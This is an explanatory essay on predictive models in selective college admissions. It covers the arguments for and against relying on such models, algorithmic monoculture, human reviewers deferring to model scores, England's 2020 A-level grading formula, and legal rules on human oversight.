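In the New York placement trial, a score and a cut-off determined which courses a student could take. Selective colleges give their models smaller roles and usually stress that people make the decisions. But the arrangements they describe this way vary widely, and in some of them people have little chance to notice a mistake.

### Five roles for a model

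| Role | Example | What people can correct | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering the files | The engineering-focused university that Lee and colleagues studied | Any score, once they read the file | Good applicants they reach after the class has filled up |
| Sorting out clear cases | GRADE in Texas | A score that a quick check shows to be wrong | Strengths that only a full reading reveals |
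| Second reader | Virginia Tech's essay scores | A score far from the human reader's | Errors that the reader and the model share |
| Check on human decisions | A possible design | Their own decision, if the model questions it | Errors the model does not flag |
| Sole decider | England's exam grades in 2020 | A single result, after an appeal | Errors that nobody appeals |

If a model were used as a check, officers would first read the files and decide. The model would then flag unusual decisions, such as the rejection of someone whose record resembles those of many admitted applicants. Its mistakes would mostly waste officers' time, although at a college with limited places, reversing a rejection takes a place from another applicant.

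### The case for relying more on models

One argument for giving models more weight is that human readers get tired and often disagree with each other. "The AI does not get tired. It doesn't get grumpy," Virginia Tech's Juan Espinoza told Gecker. In the study by Lira and colleagues, admissions officers' ratings of the same short essays had an average correlation of only 0.28. A college could reduce this inconsistency by averaging the ratings of more readers. By the standard formula, the correlation between the average ratings of two pairs of officers would be about 0.44, and between those of two groups of five about 0.66. But five readers per essay would be expensive, while a model can score every essay cheaply.

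Readers may also be biased without knowing it. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, Kleinberg and colleagues describe experiments in which people were less likely to help a stranger when others were present, but insisted that the others had made no difference. An admissions officer might likewise favour familiar schools without realising it. These experiments did not involve admissions, but the selectors at St George's show that such bias can keep applicants from getting an interview.

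A model gives the same file the same score every time, but Lee and colleagues found that retraining it can change the score. A consistent error also affects every similar applicant. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) add in *Against Predictive Optimization* that a model trained on past human judgements has all the limitations of those judgements except their inconsistency.

The last step in the argument is that a college can examine a model more thoroughly than it can examine a person. Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish between the screener, which scores applicants, and the trainer, which builds the screener from past data. An investigator can test how the screener will treat an applicant by changing one entry, as Joe Collier did at St George's. Reading the screener's code does not show this. The investigator can also examine the outcome, inputs and past cases that people gave the trainer.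 This helps to show whether a gap in admission rates comes from one of those choices or from differences in applicants' earlier schooling.

Such an investigation is possible only if the college keeps the data and the model and makes them available. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore want the law to require this, and warn that without safeguards discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now.

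Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, show how much an audit's result depends on the way it is done. They obtained about 4.2 million job applications to 156 employers, all scored by models from one vendor, pymetrics. Under American guidelines, a selection method may need scrutiny if one group's selection rate is less than four fifths of the highest group's and the difference is statistically significant. Overall, the models recommended 52.5% of applications from Black applicants and 58.3% of those from white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, so they seem to pass.

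But the guidelines apply to each job separately. Among positions with enough data, about 11% failed the test for Black applicants, and those positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. An earlier analysis by the vendor's researchers had reported only overall rates. A university that combined the figures for all its programmes could miss a similar problem.

Kleinberg and colleagues also cite their earlier work on bail in New York, which estimated that with better predictions, courts could jail 42% fewer people with no increase in crime. This shows how much a model can improve on human decisions when the aim is fairly clear, but admissions officers have more aims and disagree about them.

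### The case against

Wang and colleagues argue that people should regard a predictive system as illegitimate unless its developer can justify it. They define such a system as one that uses machine learning to predict something about a person's future and bases a decision about that person on the prediction. Their examples include a model that selects applicants by their predicted first-year grades, and their eight case studies include EAB's early-warning system, Navigate. Models that imitate past judgements, such as GRADE and Virginia Tech's essay reader, fall outside the definition.

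One objection from Wang and colleagues is that a label such as first-year grades captures only part of what a college wants. Choosing the best individuals by one measure also may not produce the best group. They give the example of a company that hires the people with the highest predicted sales and ends up with staff who are rude to customers and colleagues.

Human readers also rely on imperfect signs of merit, and they may never state what they are looking for. Kleinberg and colleagues see an advantage in models because developers must name the outcome being predicted, which lets others dispute it. A college could also predict several outcomes and let officers weigh them. This answers the objection only if the model informs officers rather than replacing them.

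Another objection is that applicants deserve individual consideration and reasons for decisions. Wang and colleagues imagine a state that grants driving licences to teenagers according to their predicted accident risk. A rejected teenager could appeal, but would have little to argue with because they would know only that the model used many facts about them. An actual Dutch system wrongly accused 30,000 parents of welfare fraud, often because of incorrect data, and the parents had no effective way to challenge the accusations. Proper appeals require staff, which reduces the savings that made the system attractive.

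Selective colleges seldom explain a rejection, even when people make the decision. A model could explain more, since GRADE already listed each applicant's strongest and weakest attributes. But such a list explains only how the model used the data, and the model can't account for an illness or a family crisis missing from the data.

Kathleen Creel, a co-author of the hiring study, argues that people whom an algorithm screens out before any human sees their application have not had a chance at the job. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) reply that a sports team that misses the playoffs still had a chance at the start of the season. They accept that human consideration might be valuable in itself, but think it is often worth little to someone who doesn't get the job. College applicants may have a further complaint if the college asked them for personal essays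 that nobody read.

Predictions can also fail when conditions change. Wang and colleagues describe a sepsis prediction tool whose developer claimed it would rank a random patient with sepsis above one without it at least 76% of the time. A later study of the tool in use found that it did so 63% of the time. Admissions have changed too, as colleges dropped test requirements and applicants began to write with chatbots.

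Human readers' experience also goes out of date, but readers can adjust as soon as they learn of a change, while a college with a graduation model has to wait years for new data on who graduated.

Finally, Wang and colleagues doubt that anyone can predict social outcomes accurately, with or without machine learning. They cite research in which a formula with two inputs did nearly as well as COMPAS, a criminal risk tool with access to 137 inputs. If the same is true in admissions, a college could publish a short formula that applicants can check, and lose little accuracy.

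Normal Tech's *AI cannot predict the future* describes a list of 27 questions that researchers provide to help people challenge predictive systems. It is reasonable to ask developers to justify a system that can deny someone a place. But rejecting the model leaves the decision to human readers, and a college should have to show that their judgements are fair too.

### When many colleges use the same model

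If one reader dislikes an application, a reader at another college may like it, but a model that many colleges share could reject the same person everywhere. Researchers call this reliance on a shared model algorithmic monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop, which one disease can destroy.

Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) is about the quality of the choices, though they also mention repeated rejection as a common concern. Suppose two colleges choose one student each, one after the other. If they share a ranking, the second college gets the second-ranked applicant. If the second college has its own equally accurate ranking, its favourite is often still available and is better on average than the runner-up on the shared list.

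This advantage of independence can outweigh a small gain in accuracy. Under fairly general conditions, each of two colleges does better by adopting a slightly more accurate shared model, whatever the other does, but together they choose worse students than if both had kept their own readers. This theorem shows that harm is possible but doesn't show that it is large, and *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) finds that the total loss is limited in a related model.

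In a study of hiring, Bommasani and colleagues found that 4% of people who applied for ten positions received no recommendations, more than chance would produce. In a simulation, applicants needed 25 applications to reduce the risk of rejection everywhere to below 0.1%, whereas ten would have been enough if the decisions had been independent. However, everyone would have received at least one recommendation by applying to every position.

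For comparison, the researchers examined an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 applications to large companies, where rejections coincided about as often as chance predicts. The comparison is imperfect because such experiments use invented applicants with similar qualifications, while real applicants differ in ways that could lead even independent employers to agree.

Using different models may not prevent the same applicants from being rejected everywhere. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) simulated 20 employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the employers had ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% would have received no interview (0.75 to the power of 20). When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. If all the employers had used the same ranking, 75% would have received none.

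These figures are for interviews rather than jobs. Twenty employers who interview the same people can't all hire them, so some will have to look further down the list. In *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023), the number of college places is fixed, so sharing a model changes which applicants miss out but not how many. When many colleges judge independently, the strongest applicants almost always get in somewhere, because at least one college is likely to recognise them. When colleges share a model, an unlucky score counts against these applicants everywhere.

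Sharing a model also has benefits in Peng and Garg's analysis. Applicants who score well receive offers from every college they apply to, so they get their first choice. Sending many applications helps less, because every college gives the applicant the same score. This matters for fairness because Common App users who submitted 15 or more applications were 2.5 times as likely as others to have attended a private school. But the analysis leaves out racial or economic bias in the model, which would spread to every college that used it.

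Raghavan, who also co-wrote the 2021 theorem, concludes with Hedden that the objection about exclusion fails but the one about lost information has some merit. They suggest that colleges or employers could combine several models into one, which would keep the benefit of differing predictions, though they are unsure whether this is practical. They also point out that discrimination may be easier to find in one shared model than in dozens of separate ones.

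### Whether people correct a model or defer to it

A human reviewer is a safeguard only if they sometimes disagree with the model for good reasons. Wang and colleagues cite research suggesting that people tend to trust algorithmic predictions over human judgement. Workload also seems to matter. The positions in the hiring study attracted an average of 2,404 applications each, and the models did not recommend 42% of the applications. Bommasani and colleagues treat these as rejected because employers could not read so many. They cite another study, with fewer applications, in which employers shortlisted people from the bottom half of the ranking between 18% and 31% of the time.

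GRADE's reviewers also had a reason to defer, because overruling a score took longer than accepting it. A college that wants independent judgement could have officers record their own scores before they see the model's and give them enough time to disagree.

Overruling a model doesn't always improve the decision, because an officer may reject an accurate score out of the same bias the model was meant to avoid. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a college with proper records can see when this happens. Suppose a calibrated model gives 200 applicants a 50% chance of graduating, and officers admit 100 of them because of their letters. If 70 of the 100 graduate, the officers probably saw something the model missed. If 50 do, their choices did not improve on the model's prediction.

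Because of selective labels, the college can't run the same test on applicants whom officers rejected despite a high score, but it could compare the rate of such rejections across groups. Direct evidence about deference in admissions is scarce, and most of what researchers know comes from hiring and other fields.

### England's exam grades in 2020

England's exam grades in 2020 are an example of a formula replacing judgement about individuals. In March, the government cancelled that summer's exams because of the pandemic, including A-levels, which pupils take at about 18 and on which universities base most of their offers. Teachers predicted each pupil's grade in each subject and ranked the pupils from strongest to weakest. Ofqual, the exam regulator, then used a formula to standardise the results.

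Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) explains the method with an example school. For each grade, the formula calculated the share of pupils who should reach it:

expected share = past share + match rate × (national prediction for this year's pupils − national prediction for past pupils)

The national predictions show how pupils with similar results in earlier exams usually do. The match rate reflects how many pupils have earlier results on record. At the example school, 42.7% of past pupils had earned a B or better. The national predictions were 43.7% for the 2020 pupils and 38.3% for past ones, and the match rate was 0.89:

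42.7% + 0.89 × (43.7% − 38.3%) = 47.5%

The school had 35 pupils in the subject, so 17 of them would receive a B or better. The pupil ranked 17th got a B and the one ranked 18th a C, whatever grades their teacher had predicted. The pupil ranked last failed, because the formula predicted that about 3% of the group would fail. A final national adjustment could change the grades of pupils close to a boundary.

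In classes too small for reliable statistics, teachers' grades counted for more. In larger classes, the formula used the teachers' ranking and ignored the grades. Yet *Misleading A level claims debunked* (2020), a post on the government blog The Education Hub, defended the system by saying that teachers' grades were only ever meant to be one part of the process.

Ofqual had a good reason not to accept the teachers' grades unchanged. Those grades would have raised the share of A*s, the highest grade, from 7.7% to 13.9% in one year. Teachers told Ofqual that they had generally predicted how pupils would perform on a good day. Some schools were also more generous than others, so pupils with strict teachers would have lost out.

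When the results appeared on 13 August, the formula had lowered 39.1% of the teachers' grades and raised 2.2%. Most reductions were by one grade, but 3.5% of all grades fell by two or more, according to Research Professional News' *But Ucas reveals record number of disadvantaged young people heading to university*. Because most pupils took several subjects, about two thirds of all pupils had at least one grade lowered, judging by the figures in Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020).

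| Type of school | Grades lowered | A or A* in 2019 | A or A* under the formula | A or A* after the withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private schools | 34% | 43% | 49% | 60% |
| Academies (state schools) | 40% | 23% | 25% | 36% |
| Sixth-form colleges | 40% | 22% | 22% | 32% |
| Further education colleges | 46% | 12% | 14% | 24% |

Private schools did well partly because they had more small classes. About 8% of their results came from small classes where students kept the grades their teachers gave them, compared with 0.6% at sixth-form colleges.

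Disadvantaged pupils lost most from the standardisation, according to a press report, AACRAO's *Almost 40% of teacher A-level assessments downgraded*. *A-level Results 2020* (Lenon, 2020) attributes this partly to their weaker earlier exam results, which the formula took into account. But the formula used those results only to measure how a school's pupils had changed. If a school's pupils had always had weak earlier results, the national predictions for its past and current pupils would cancel out, and the school's low past grades would limit its current pupils' grades instead.

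Ofqual found no evidence of systematic bias against disadvantaged pupils, even though the formula lowered their grades more often than other pupils'. This is possible because the regulators checked whether gaps between groups had widened compared with earlier years. Lowering disadvantaged pupils' grades more often can restore a gap that teachers' grades would have narrowed, without making it wider than before.

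Ofqual also defended the formula's accuracy. In tests on 2019 results, the formula came within one grade for more than 90% of pupils in 51 of 55 A-level subjects. But one grade can decide whether a university accepts someone. The tests also assumed that teachers had ranked their pupils correctly.

Pupils with wrong grades had to rely on appeals. Three days before the results, HEPI's *A-Levels 2020* (2020) had warned that the grounds for appeal might be too narrow for most schools. Ofqual's guidance gave one example of a school that expected very different grades from previous years because its pupils were unusually strong or weak. A single strong pupil in an otherwise typical group might not fit that description.

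On 17 August, Ofqual announced that it would award the teachers' grades, and pupils kept the formula's grade if it was higher. The education secretary said in *Gavin Williamson* (2020) that the process had caused more unfairness than appeals could reasonably resolve. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021) found that staff had done little checking of individual results before publication. The regulator considered it foreseeable that people would be concerned about pupils whose grades were far below their teachers' predictions. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had used different formulas and also went back to schools' grades.

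Returning to human judgement made the results less equal in at least one respect. At grade A and above, the gap between private schools and academies was 20 percentage points in 2019, 23 under the formula and 24 after the formula was withdrawn. Part of the increase arose because more private-school pupils were close to an A. Ofqual's chair had some reason to tell Parliament, in *Written submission from Roger Taylor, Chair of Ofqual*, that relying on teachers alone might increase disadvantage.

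The formula failed as a replacement mainly because it used so little information about each pupil, only a position in a ranking and the school's record, with no exam paper or coursework. An admissions model that uses an applicant's whole file has more information, but its errors would also reach applicants uncorrected if a college relied on appeals to find them.

### Rules on human oversight

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classifies systems that determine admission to educational institutions as high-risk. Institutions that use them must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. The systems must be designed so that these people can override them and to help them stay aware of the tendency to rely on them too much. The Act exempts systems that play only a minor role in decisions, including some that check decisions people have already made, but it doesn't exempt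 systems that profile individuals, as most applicant-scoring systems probably do. These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

American rules vary by state. Colorado passed a law in 2024 that covered decisions about educational enrolment, but its legislature postponed the law before it took effect. California's privacy regulations on automated decisions, which also cover enrolment, require compliance from January 2027. Under these regulations, a prediction informs a human reviewer rather than replacing one only if the reviewer knows how to interpret it, considers it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. But the regulations apply to businesses, so they do not cover most public and non-profit colleges.

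The most direct guidance for American admissions offices is the section on AI that the National Association for College Admission Counseling added to its ethics guide in 2025. Gecker reports that the values it says colleges should follow include transparency, fairness, integrity and "respect for student dignity." Hiding a model's role from applicants would be hard to reconcile with these values, but each college can still decide how much of the reading a model may do.
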